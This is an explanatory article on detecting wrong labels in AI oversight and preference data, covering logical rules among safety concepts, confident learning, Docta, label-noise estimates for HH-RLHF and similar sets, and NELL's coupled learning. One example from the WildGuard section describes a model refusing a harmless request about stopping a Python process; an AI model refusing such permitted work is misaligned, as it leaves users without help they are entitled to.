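# Using logical relations among learned concepts to find errors in human feedback labels

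## What does it mean to check labels against the logic of the concepts?

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots use judgements about the systems' outputs to train or evaluate them. A person or another AI model reads an answer and records, for example, that it is unsafe, that it is a refusal, or that it is better than another answer to the same request. These judgements are called oversight data, and some of them are wrong. One way to look for errors is to collect several related judgements about the same answer and check whether they can all be true together. An annotator who marks an answer as safe and also as giving instructions for self-harm has almost certainly made a mistake, and a simple program can detect the contradiction without reading the answer. How many of the wrong labels can such checks find, and what has to be true before anyone can rely on them?

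### Oversight data and reward models

Much oversight data comes from paid workers. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic describes using such workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In preference selection, the worker sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers use those picks. They first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that its scores agree with the picks. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The first step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a worker prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. If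 a worker picks the other answer by mistake, the resulting correction to the scores is roughly seven times as large as it would be for a correct pick, because the correction grows with the distance between prediction and label.

A reward model can also have several outputs, called reward heads, that each score one attribute. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, built one with five heads, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Each head gives a score from 1 to 5, and the average serves as the reward. Two AI models, not people, produced the training labels. They point out that a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can get similar overall scores for different reasons. For example, the first might get 2 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 4 for everything else, which averages 3.8. The second would have the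 same average if it got 5 for accuracy, 2 for coverage and 4 for everything else.

Several outputs can contradict each other, unlike a single score of 3.8. But these five attributes place few logical constraints on each other, since an answer can be clear but inaccurate, or complete but badly organised. Safety concepts are more closely related logically, so the example below uses them.

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the correct ones. It can be random, as when a tired worker clicks the wrong box, or systematic, as when a whole team takes its guidelines to mean that any mention of suicide is unsafe. Whether a label is correct always depends on the policy being applied. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical healthcare startup that wants its chatbot to give general wellness explanations but refuse diagnostic prescriptions. A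 safety classifier that learned a stricter norm may flag the wellness advice as unsafe, which is an error under the startup's policy.

### Rules among concepts

A concept here is a property or relation that someone trains a classifier to recognise, such as "unsafe" or "refusal". *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) defines two kinds of rule that can relate concepts, using noun phrases as the items to classify. Mutual exclusion means that two concepts cannot both apply to the same item, so nothing is both a city and an animal. Subsumption means that any item that fits one concept also fits a broader one, so every cat is an animal.

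Mutual exclusion and subsumption also occur in oversight data. An answer that gives instructions for self-harm cannot also be a full refusal, so those two labels are mutually exclusive. Instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm content, so the broader label subsumes the narrower one. In *R²-Guard*, Kang and Li (2024) built subsumption rules into a safety filter: "self-harm/instructions" implies "self-harm", and "self-harm" implies "unsafe". They criticized earlier filters for treating the categories as unrelated.

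Two yes-or-no labels allow four combinations. Exclusion and subsumption each rule out exactly one of them, as Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015) show in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*. Exclusion rules out a yes on both labels. Subsumption rules out a yes on the narrow label with a no on the broad one. If the labels are unrelated, such as "carnivore" and "yellow" for animals, all four combinations are allowed.

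Some concepts are relations between two things, and a type check tests whether both things are of the right kind. "Appropriate refusal", for example, can hold only between a harmful request and an answer that refuses it. For *WildGuard*, a moderation tool with its own dataset, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge separately whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was a refusal and whether the answer was harmful, so these judgments can be used for such a check. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) and the model declines to give instructions for acts of violence. The answer is a refusal but the request is harmless, so the label "appropriate refusal" would fail the type check.

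An ontology is a list of concepts together with the rules among them. In *Exploiting Ontology Structures and Unlabeled Data for Learning*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013) represent it as the set of yes/no label combinations that the rules permit. A combination in this set is a legal labelling, such as "unsafe, but not about self-harm", and any other combination is a violation, such as "self-harm instructions, and safe". Balcan and colleagues also assume that the correct labels always form a legal labelling, which is why a violation shows that at least one label is wrong.

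### Four labels on one answer

Suppose an annotator answers four questions about each answer a chatbot gives. Is it unsafe (U)? Does it contain self-harm content (S)? Does it give self-harm instructions (I)? Is it a full refusal (R)? There are three rules:

- I implies S
- S implies U
- I excludes R

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The first two rules put U, S and I in a chain, which allows only four patterns: none of them, U alone, U with S, or all three. The three patterns without I can each occur with or without R, which gives six combinations. The pattern with I can occur only without R, which adds one more. So 7 of the 16 combinations are legal.

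For each legal labelling, the table shows what happens when that labelling is the true one and the annotator gets exactly one of the four labels wrong.

| True labels (the rest are "no") | A mistake on these labels breaks a rule | A mistake on these labels passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | S, I | U, R |
| R | S, I | U, R |
| U | I | U, S, R |
| U, R | I | U, S, R |
| U, S | U | S, I, R |
| U, S, R | U, I | S, R |
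| U, S, I | U, S, R | I |

The last row describes an answer that gives self-harm instructions. An annotator could get one label wrong in four ways, and three of them break a rule. Forgetting U would record self-harm content in a safe answer, forgetting S would record self-harm instructions without self-harm content, and wrongly adding R would record instructions inside a full refusal. The fourth mistake, overlooking the instructions, breaks no rule, because the remaining labels, U and S, are also the correct record for an answer that depicts self-harm without explaining how to do it. The check therefore misses an error about the worst part of the answer, its instructions.

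The first row of the table is an answer with none of the four properties. Wrongly adding S or I breaks a rule, because each requires a broader label that is absent. Wrongly adding U or R breaks no rule, so the check detects two of the four possible errors. Across the whole table it detects 12 of 28. This figure counts each possible error once, although some true records and some mistakes are far more common than others.

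The type check extends the example with a label H for a harmful request, a label A for an appropriate refusal, and a rule that A requires both H and R. Of the 64 possible combinations of the six labels, 17 satisfy the rules. Since A requires R, and R cannot go with I, the rules also imply that an answer that gives self-harm instructions can never be an appropriate refusal, although nobody wrote that down as a rule. For an answer that gives instructions in reply to a harmful request, four of the six possible single mistakes now violate a rule. The two that still go undetected are overlooking I and misjudging the request as harmless.

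One complication in real records is that a blank does not mean "no". Ding and colleagues treat missing labels as unknown and use the rules to fill them in. If an annotator ticks only I, then S and U must be yes and R must be no. A program that read the blanks as "no" would report a violation in a record that contains no mistake.

Classifiers also usually produce probabilities, so someone has to choose a cut-off before the labels can be checked. When Kang and Li generated artificial training scores for their filter, they discarded every sample with a probability above 0.5 for "self-harm/instructions" and below 0.5 for "self-harm". Under this rule, a sample with 0.51 for "self-harm/instructions" and 0.49 for "self-harm" is a violation, but one with 0.49 and 0.10 is not, even though the second pair is much stranger.

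### What a violation proves

Platanios and colleagues reason that when predictions break a rule, at least one of the classifiers must be making an error. The violation doesn't show which one. If a record has both I and R, the answer may be a refusal that someone mistook for instructions, or a set of instructions with an apology at the top that someone mistook for a refusal.

When oversight data violates a rule, a human label may be wrong, as with the worker who reads only the apology. A classifier's prediction may also be wrong. For example, a person correctly marks I, but the self-harm classifier returns "no" for S because the answer used coded slang. The rule itself may be wrong too, which is easy to forget because rules like the three above look like common sense.

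The logical rules are only as good as the definitions of the concepts they relate. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the documentation for its content filter, defines self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. For example, an answer might decline to help a user hurt themselves, describe what such a crisis can look like, and give a helpline number. An annotator could reasonably mark S and R and leave U unmarked. Those labels break the rule "S implies U", but each is defensible, because the rule is too strong for such a wide definition of self-harm content.

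"I excludes R" is just as sensitive to wording. Rao and colleagues told their annotators to count a selective refusal, which helps with part of a request and declines the rest, as a refusal. An answer can then refuse one part, give self-harm instructions in another, and correctly carry both labels, so R in the example has to mean a full refusal. Their annotators did not count an answer that first refuses and then complies, but *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) does, because its refusal label records only whether the assistant states somewhere that it cannot or will not do what the user asked. Pooling those refusal labels with a set of harm labels could produce violations even if every label were correct.

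*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) instead gives each answer to a harmful request exactly one outcome label. An answer that contains usable harmful help is labeled as harmful help even if it also contains refusal phrases. Workers can't record both harmful help and refusal for the same answer, so checking for that contradiction will never find an error, even when a worker has picked the wrong label.

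Rules with known exceptions can be softened. Ding and colleagues give the forbidden combination a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 is a strict ban and 1 is no rule. Kang and Li attach a separate weight to each of their rules. Breaking a softened rule is evidence of a mistake but doesn't prove one.

### Errors that go together

Drawing conclusions about error rates from these checks also requires the idea of conditional independence. Two sources of labels are conditionally independent if, once the true label is fixed, knowing one source's errors doesn't help predict the other's. Balcan and colleagues use a version of this under the name "independence given the labeling". The condition concerns only errors, so the labels themselves can still be related. Two competent annotators, for example, will agree most of the time because both are responding to the same answer.

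Suppose the S and I classifiers each miss one in ten of the answers that truly give self-harm instructions, and that U and R are always right. If the misses are independent, then in 9 of every 100 such answers the S classifier fails while the I classifier succeeds, and each of those 9 is a violation. Now suppose the same coded slang causes both classifiers to miss exactly the same answers. Each is still wrong 10 times in 100, but those 10 answers are labeled only U, which is legal, so there are no violations.

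Shared errors are a realistic possibility in a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained their five heads separately, but all five use the same internal representation of the request and answer, so anything that representation leaves out is unavailable to every head. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) includes a similar dependence in its mathematical model. It treats each recorded score as a hidden true score plus a random error, and assumes that the error in the overall preference score tends to move in the same direction as the errors in the scores for single attributes.

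## How often are feedback labels wrong, and how are the wrong ones usually found?

Estimates of how many feedback labels are wrong vary widely. HH-RLHF is a set of about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless assistants (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Estimates of its error rate range from about 5% for one part of the data to 39% for the training set. They differ partly because some software counts unusual labels as wrong, and partly because it is hard to define a wrong label.

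### Slips, patterns, invented opinions and disagreement

Careless slips cause fewer wrong labels when several people label each answer. If three annotators each mislabel 20% of answers, independently of one another, the majority label is wrong for 10.4% of answers.

Majority voting does not correct an error that annotators share. If all three annotators misread the guidelines in the same way on 20% of answers, the majority label is wrong on 20%, and adding a hundred more annotators with the same misreading would not help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could have a similar effect, since annotators who work for long periods under distressing conditions might all start to reward a different kind of answer. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements.

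People also answer questions they have no opinion about. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to annotation. If an annotator has no view on which of two greetings is better, neither choice would be a mistake, but a reward model trained on that choice is learning from a random label.

Annotators can genuinely disagree without either making an error. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may apply their reading perfectly, so asking either of them again would not reveal a problem. One of their labels is wrong only if the developer's policy defines "helpful" and the annotator departed from that definition.

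### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for invented opinions in two datasets with scores on a scale of about 100 points. One was PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers. The researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM that the same person had scored, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs (20%).

In 44 of those cases the request, the answer and the model were exactly the same. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the annotator having no opinion, 14 to an opinion constructed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. These are interpretations of the scores, since nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking.

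The other dataset, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

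The more inconsistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. This shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the panel, but it is not an error rate, because the consistent annotators might be consistently too strict, and removing people from a small panel will change some close votes anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce better reward models.

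### Swapped preferences

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had picked it.

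Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In 42 cases, participants gave a reason that described the answer they had just rejected.

The 91% is not a label error rate either, because in an ordinary labelling job the first click goes into the dataset and nobody swaps it. Wu's page also showed only one answer, without its A or B label, which made a swap harder to notice than on platforms that keep both answers in view. In 69 cases the annotator's reason still fitted the original choice, which suggests that those people had a real preference and did not challenge what the page showed. The experiment does weaken the case for asking annotators to justify their labels, a common safeguard, because people can write a plausible justification for a choice they never made.

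More direct evidence of noise comes from Wu's participants, who agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. Wu infers from the 63% that 10–15% of the labels are noise. The estimate rises to about 25% if two people each err independently at the same rate e, because they then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Both estimates assume that every pair of responses has a correct label, which may not be true when the two are almost equally good.

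### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped up to 50% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and trained reward models on the results. The reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred answer and the other one, halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

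This can happen under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 20% of the labels then flip at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap falls by about half, to 1.05. A still scores higher, so the accuracy is unchanged.

A smaller margin therefore does not prove that a reward model ranks answers badly. Wu's other tests showed more practical damage. When corrupted reward models were used to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit over a random pick shrank as the corruption increased and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising.

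The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Annotators are presumably more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so random flips may understate the harm. A developer who monitors only accuracy would see little sign of trouble when 10% of labels are wrong.

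### Less harmful is not harmless

The "harmless" part of HH-RLHF has a further problem that isn't label noise but easily leads to it. Annotators saw two answers to a provocative request and picked the more harmful one, without a definition of harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the answers judged less harmful. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

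Labeling the less harmful answer in each pair "safe" will produce a wrong label more than four times in ten, even if the comparisons are correct. An answer can be less harmful than another and still be harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues did not test whether the comparisons themselves were correct.

### Confident learning

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that collecting ten judgements on each of seven labels for two million online comments would cost about two million dollars, even at 1.5 cents per judgement. Developers can instead use software to pick out suspicious labels for review.

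A popular method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021 and the software package Cleanlab implements. It starts by training several versions of a classifier on the suspect labels, each of which leaves out a different part of the data. The prediction for each answer then comes from a version that was not trained on that answer's label.

The method then sets a threshold for each label. For "unsafe", the threshold is the average probability of "unsafe" that the classifier assigns to answers recorded as unsafe. Separate thresholds help because classifiers often assign lower probabilities to rare labels.

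Suppose there are 1,000 answers, 800 recorded as safe and 200 as unsafe, and the thresholds come out at 0.9 for "safe" and 0.7 for "unsafe". The method counts the answers that reach a threshold:

| | Confidently predicted safe | Confidently predicted unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as safe (800) | 570 | 30 |
| Recorded as unsafe (200) | 15 | 135 |

The other 250 answers reach neither threshold, so the method accounts for them by scaling the counts in each row up to the row's full total. The 30 becomes 40 and the 15 becomes 20, which gives an estimated error rate of 60 in 1,000, or 6%. One version of the method then flags the 40 answers labelled "safe" for which the classifier most strongly favours "unsafe", and the 20 labelled "unsafe" for which it most strongly favours "safe".

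### Reading the published noise ratios

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five feedback datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

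Pan and colleagues calculate these figures, which they call estimated noise ratios, by dividing the number of flagged items by the total. They report no human check of the flags.

The figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the errors by a lot. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have split the pairs and treated each answer separately as "chosen" or "rejected". But the same answer can beat a worse one and lose to a better one, so its text alone does not determine whether it won. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that a classifier was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate when it judged one answer alone than when it compared two.

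A classifier that cannot do its task will disagree with correct labels as well as wrong ones. If both labels are equally common, random guesses will disagree with half of them, which is close to the SHP figure. This is less of a problem for the low figures from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, because those datasets include scores for individual answers.

Another 2026 audit, described in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, kept the HH-RLHF pairs together and used a detector that flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 31.5% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. The 18.4% depends heavily on the judge, so it is not a reliable estimate of the dataset's error rate. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in total, while at least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 and all three on only 38.

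### Docta and its neighbours

Zhu and colleagues built a tool called Docta that finds suspicious labels without training a classifier on them. An existing language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Docta assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label, so it attributes any disagreement among their recorded labels to errors.

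In the simplest case, every label has the same probability e of being wrong. Two neighbours' labels then differ when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of neighbouring pairs disagree, e is 10%. In real data, annotators may miss unsafe answers more often than they wrongly flag safe ones, so Docta also counts patterns of agreement among groups of three neighbours. This gives it enough equations to estimate both error rates and the true share of each label. The calculation assumes that errors on neighbouring texts are conditionally independent.

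Docta finds individual errors by comparing each answer's label with the labels of its neighbours. Suppose an answer is labelled safe, but only two of its ten neighbours are. Docta computes the cosine similarity between the shares of neighbours labelled safe and unsafe (0.2, 0.8) and the answer's own label (1, 0), which is 0.24. If nine of the ten neighbours were labelled safe, the score would be 0.99.

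Docta then ranks all the records labeled "safe" by score and flags the lowest, using the estimated error rates to decide how many. Suppose 60% of answers are truly safe, 95% of those are labeled correctly, and 62% of all records are labeled "safe". Then 0.57/0.62, or 92%, of the "safe" labels are right, and Docta flags the bottom 8%. It does the same for the records labeled "unsafe".

Zhu and colleagues applied this to eleven safety datasets. Seven of them contain the same online comments, from a collection called Civil Comments, but each dataset has a different label.

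| Dataset | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: obscene | 2.22% |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.74% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 3.95% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% |
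| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% |

The average share flagged is 6.16%, but people did not verify all of these flags. The highest figure, for Anthropic Harmless (the harmless part of HH-RLHF), is also partly an artefact of how the data was labelled. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation in each "harmless", although both could be harmful. Docta estimated that the resulting labels were wrong about half the time in each direction, which is no better than chance. When they kept the pairs together, Docta flagged only 5.4%.

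Docta treats the seven Civil Comments labels as seven separate datasets, so it cannot detect contradictions between them. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least about 30% of its raters had said so, but needed only about 10% for severe toxicity. If 20% of raters choose "toxic" and 15% choose "severely toxic", the comment is labeled severely toxic but not toxic. This breaks the subsumption rule that every severely toxic comment is also toxic, even though no rater made a mistake.

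### How many errors do the detectors find?

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels the detector flags. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people only have to check the flagged labels. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many errors the detector missed.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing to find wrong labels in benchmarks of preferences and multiple-choice questions. The method estimates the ability of the test-takers together with the properties of each question. A question that strong test-takers fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key. With 114 AI models as the test-takers, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.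 The unflagged items could still include many errors. If the method had flagged 5% of items, for example, it would have found only 59% of the mislabelled or subjective items.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately adding errors to the labels. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this to test a tool called Relabeler. Relabeler first accepts every label that matches the majority of its neighbours, treats the rest as suspect, and trains a classifier on the accepted labels. It then accepts any suspect label that matches the classifier's prediction, and repeats until nothing changes.

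On a two-class text dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted, 97.8% of Relabeler's corrections were right, and 5.9% of all labels were wrong afterwards. Because there are only two classes, these figures imply that Relabeler fixed about 87% of the errors. One version of Docta fixed about 85% by the same calculation, but only 68.5% of its corrections were right, so it also introduced about 16 errors per 100 labels. Relabeler did much worse on source code with 20% of the labels corrupted, where only 33% of its corrections were right.

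Recall can also be low on real errors. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) measured precision and recall on handwriting transcriptions. At the strictest settings, precision was high but recall fell below 30%. With looser settings, the framework found more errors but also flagged more correct transcriptions that were hard to read.

### Consistent mistakes look normal

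Confident learning and Docta both check a label against other labels in the same dataset, so they work only if most of those are right. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a case where this failed, in a collection of 400,000 labelled document images. Nobody had specified the boundaries between the categories, so the same mistakes recurred throughout the data. A classifier trained on the labels learned to repeat the mistakes with high confidence, so the audit needed human review to establish the error rate. People also discovered a scoring bug in UltraFeedback by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

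The same thing could happen with safety labels. Suppose, as before, that a team marks any mention of suicide as unsafe, even in answers that only give a helpline number. The classifier used in confident learning learns to predict "unsafe" for these answers, so they are counted in the bottom right cell of the count matrix, where the recorded and predicted labels match. Docta gives them a perfect score because their neighbours are also labelled "unsafe". If one annotator then correctly marks a helpline answer as safe, both methods are likely to flag that label, and an automatic correction would wrongly change it to "unsafe".

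## Where did training many classifiers under shared rules first work?

Rules that relate different concepts might catch some of the consistent mistakes that confident learning and Docta miss. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early large-scale test of such rules. It began reading web pages continuously in January 2010 and recorded facts about categories, such as "Pittsburgh is a city", and relations, such as "the Maple Leafs play hockey".

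NELL started with only about a dozen examples of each category and relation. A later version had 293 categories and 461 relations (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018, *Never-Ending Learning*). NELL recognised each in several ways, such as by a name's spelling and by the words around it, so it had to learn more than 4,100 functions. Over a million constraints linked these functions, and Mitchell and colleagues consider those links the main reason NELL could learn so much from so few examples.

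### Why a single category drifts

A program with a dozen examples of cities can collect more by bootstrapping. It looks for phrases that often surround the known examples, uses those phrases to find new examples, and repeats. From Chicago and Rome it might learn "mayor of X", which leads to more cities, but also "live in X", which fits California and Europe just as well. Once the program accepts California as a city, it starts to count phrases typical of states as evidence for cities, and the errors grow from round to round, which researchers call semantic drift.

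Carlson (2010), in *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning*, gives an example from web text. The program started with 15 countries, and its best phrases for finding more included "war with X", "invasion of X" and "ambassador to X". These phrases suit countries, but they also brought in "planet Earth", "North Africa" and Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The mistake could not be detected from the starting examples, because none of them showed what isn't a country. When Carlson had the program discard phrases that often occurred with members of rival categories, such as cities, the best phrases became more specific, like "countries other than X".

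### Three kinds of coupling

Carlson's term for training many classifiers together under shared rules is coupling, and the thesis describes three kinds:

- An output constraint, such as mutual exclusion or subsumption, links two classifiers that judge the same item.
- A compositional constraint links a classifier for pairs to a classifier for one member of the pair. If "x has its headquarters in y" holds, then "x is a company" must hold too. This is a type check.
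- Multi-view agreement links two classifiers for the same concept that use different information. One might judge whether "Pittsburgh" is a city from its spelling and the other from the surrounding words, and the two answers must match.

Earlier researchers had used one category's examples as counterexamples for another. Carlson's contribution was to train categories and relations together, so each could constrain the other as both grew.

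### One round of the Coupled Pattern Learner

The Coupled Pattern Learner, the part of NELL that learned phrases, used exclusion rules and type checks. In Carlson's main experiment, it processed 514 million sentences from 200 million web pages. Each category began with 15 examples and five phrases.

A round starts with extraction. The learner collects the names that appear in the phrases it accepted in the previous round and keeps the 1,000 names per category that occur with the most phrases. It also uses accepted names to collect new phrases.

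It then filters these candidates with a soft version of mutual exclusion. It keeps a name only if the name occurs with the category's phrases at least three times as often as with the phrases of rival categories. Suppose "Freetown" occurs 30 times with phrases for countries and 12 times with phrases for cities. The learner rejects it as a country, because 30 is less than three times 12. With 8 occurrences in the city phrases, it would have passed. A strict ban, though simpler, would reject "China" as a country as soon as one web page mentioned china plates. Carlson did not test how much the results depended on the factor of three, and used ten in a later system.

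Next, the learner ranks the remaining names by how many different accepted phrases they occur with, and the remaining phrases by the share of their occurrences that include an accepted name. If "nations like X" occurs 1,000 times, 400 of them with an accepted country name, its score is 0.4.

Finally, the learner promotes up to 100 names and five phrases per category and treats them as correct from then on. Each name needs support from at least two accepted phrases, and each phrase from at least two accepted names. Pairs of names must also pass the type check, which requires that both names be at least candidates for the right categories and that neither already belong to a rival one.

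### Ten rounds with and without the rules

Carlson ran the learner for ten rounds, then ran it again without the exclusion rules and type checks. Paid workers judged 30 random items for each concept. Three workers judged each item, and the majority vote decided. Precision here is the share of promoted items that were correct.

| | Categories | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with rules | 78% | 89% |
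| Precision without rules | 41% | 69% |
| Precision without rules, same number of items | 62% | 79% |
| Average items promoted with rules | 360 | 95 |
| Average items promoted without rules | 960 | 463 |

With the rules, the learner was more precise on 55 concepts and less precise on 12. Some small categories had very low precision without them. For kitchen items, the learner promoted 900 names without the rules, and about 3% were correct. With the rules, it promoted 11, and about 73% were correct.

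Part of the gap arises because the learner without rules kept adding names after it had used up the easy ones. Carlson therefore also compared equal numbers of items from each learner, counting only those added earliest. This shrank the gap for categories from 37 percentage points to 16, and the smaller figure is probably a fairer measure of how much the rules improve the choice of items.

The rules also reduced the number of correct items. Across all promoted category names, precision was 79% with the rules and 42% without. This is about 285 correct and 75 wrong names per category with the rules, and about 400 correct and 560 wrong without them. Five of the 12 losses were relations for which the coupled learner promoted nothing. For one of these, "company has an office in country", the learner without rules found 195 pairs at 90% precision.

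Carlson applied the same rules to a program that copies names from lists on web pages, where they can discard correct names along with wrong ones. Given six US states, the program finds a page listing members of the House of Representatives and extracts all 50 states, along with Guam and Puerto Rico. If Guam is already recorded in a category that cannot overlap with states, the program discards everything from that page, including the 50 states.

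In all these experiments the rules filtered labels that the program had made itself. People supplied the starting examples, and the learner accepted those without checking them. The rules therefore probably helped more than they would with oversight data. A wrong label from NELL led to more wrong labels in the next round, so removing one early could prevent many, whereas wrong labels in a fixed set of human judgements don't multiply. Rejecting a correct label also did little harm, because NELL could find plenty of other names on the web. A developer who discards a correct human label loses work that someone was paid to do.

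### Which rules did the work?

An earlier experiment separated the effects of the rules. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, trained a similar learner on 30 concepts and removed one group of rules at a time. After 15 rounds, the precision was:

| | All rules | Type checks only | Exclusion and subsumption only |
|---|---|---|---|
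| Categories | 83% | 63% | 79% |
| Relations | 84% | 66% | 42% |

Exclusion and subsumption mattered most for categories, and type checks mattered most for relations. For "athlete plays for team", precision was 100% with all the rules and 0% without type checks. Results for relations also got worse without exclusion and subsumption, presumably because type checks depend on accurate categories. The advantage of using all the rules over type checks alone grew from 6 points after five rounds to 20 after fifteen.

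Some categories drifted even with every rule in place. Only 40% of the names promoted as countries were correct, and many of the rest were regions such as "Baltic Republics". The economic sector category drifted into academic fields such as "Behavioral Science". Exclusion can reject a wrong name only if the name belongs to a mutually exclusive category on the list, and this list had no category for regions or academic fields. Carlson and colleagues expected more categories to help.

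The later experiment gives that idea mixed support. It had 44 categories instead of 16, and precision after ten rounds was 77% for hobbies, up from 40% in the earlier experiment. For economic sectors it was 60%, up from 57%, even though academic fields had been added as a category. The learner had also changed between the two experiments, so the extra categories may not explain even the improvement for hobbies.

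### How a bad concept spoils its neighbours

Sports equipment was the coupled learner's worst category in the 2010 experiment, with a precision of 20%. The relation "sport uses equipment", which depended on that category for type checks, reached only 33%. One of the pairs the learner promoted was (soccer, player). The type check should have rejected this pair, since a player isn't a piece of equipment. But the check relied on phrases that the learner itself had accepted for equipment, and "player" must have occurred with at least one of them, so an error in the category let a related error in the relation through.

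The same thing could happen with oversight data. If a classifier for harmful requests is poor, a type check on "appropriate refusal" that relies on it will accept bad labels and reject good ones.

Other errors got through because the rules were too loose. The relation "state has capital city" drifted towards "state contains city", and its precision was lower with the rules (60%) than without them (70%). A type check can't catch this error, because a city that isn't the capital is still a city. Carlson suggested adding the rule that a state has only one capital, so that the learner could discard phrases that produced several capitals for one state.

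### NELL's first run

The full NELL system, described in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), combined the phrase learner with a component that extracted items from lists and tables, one that used spelling, and one that inferred new relations from old ones. NELL accepted an item if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several agreed on it with less confidence. Exclusion rules and type checks still applied, and this version never removed an item it had accepted.

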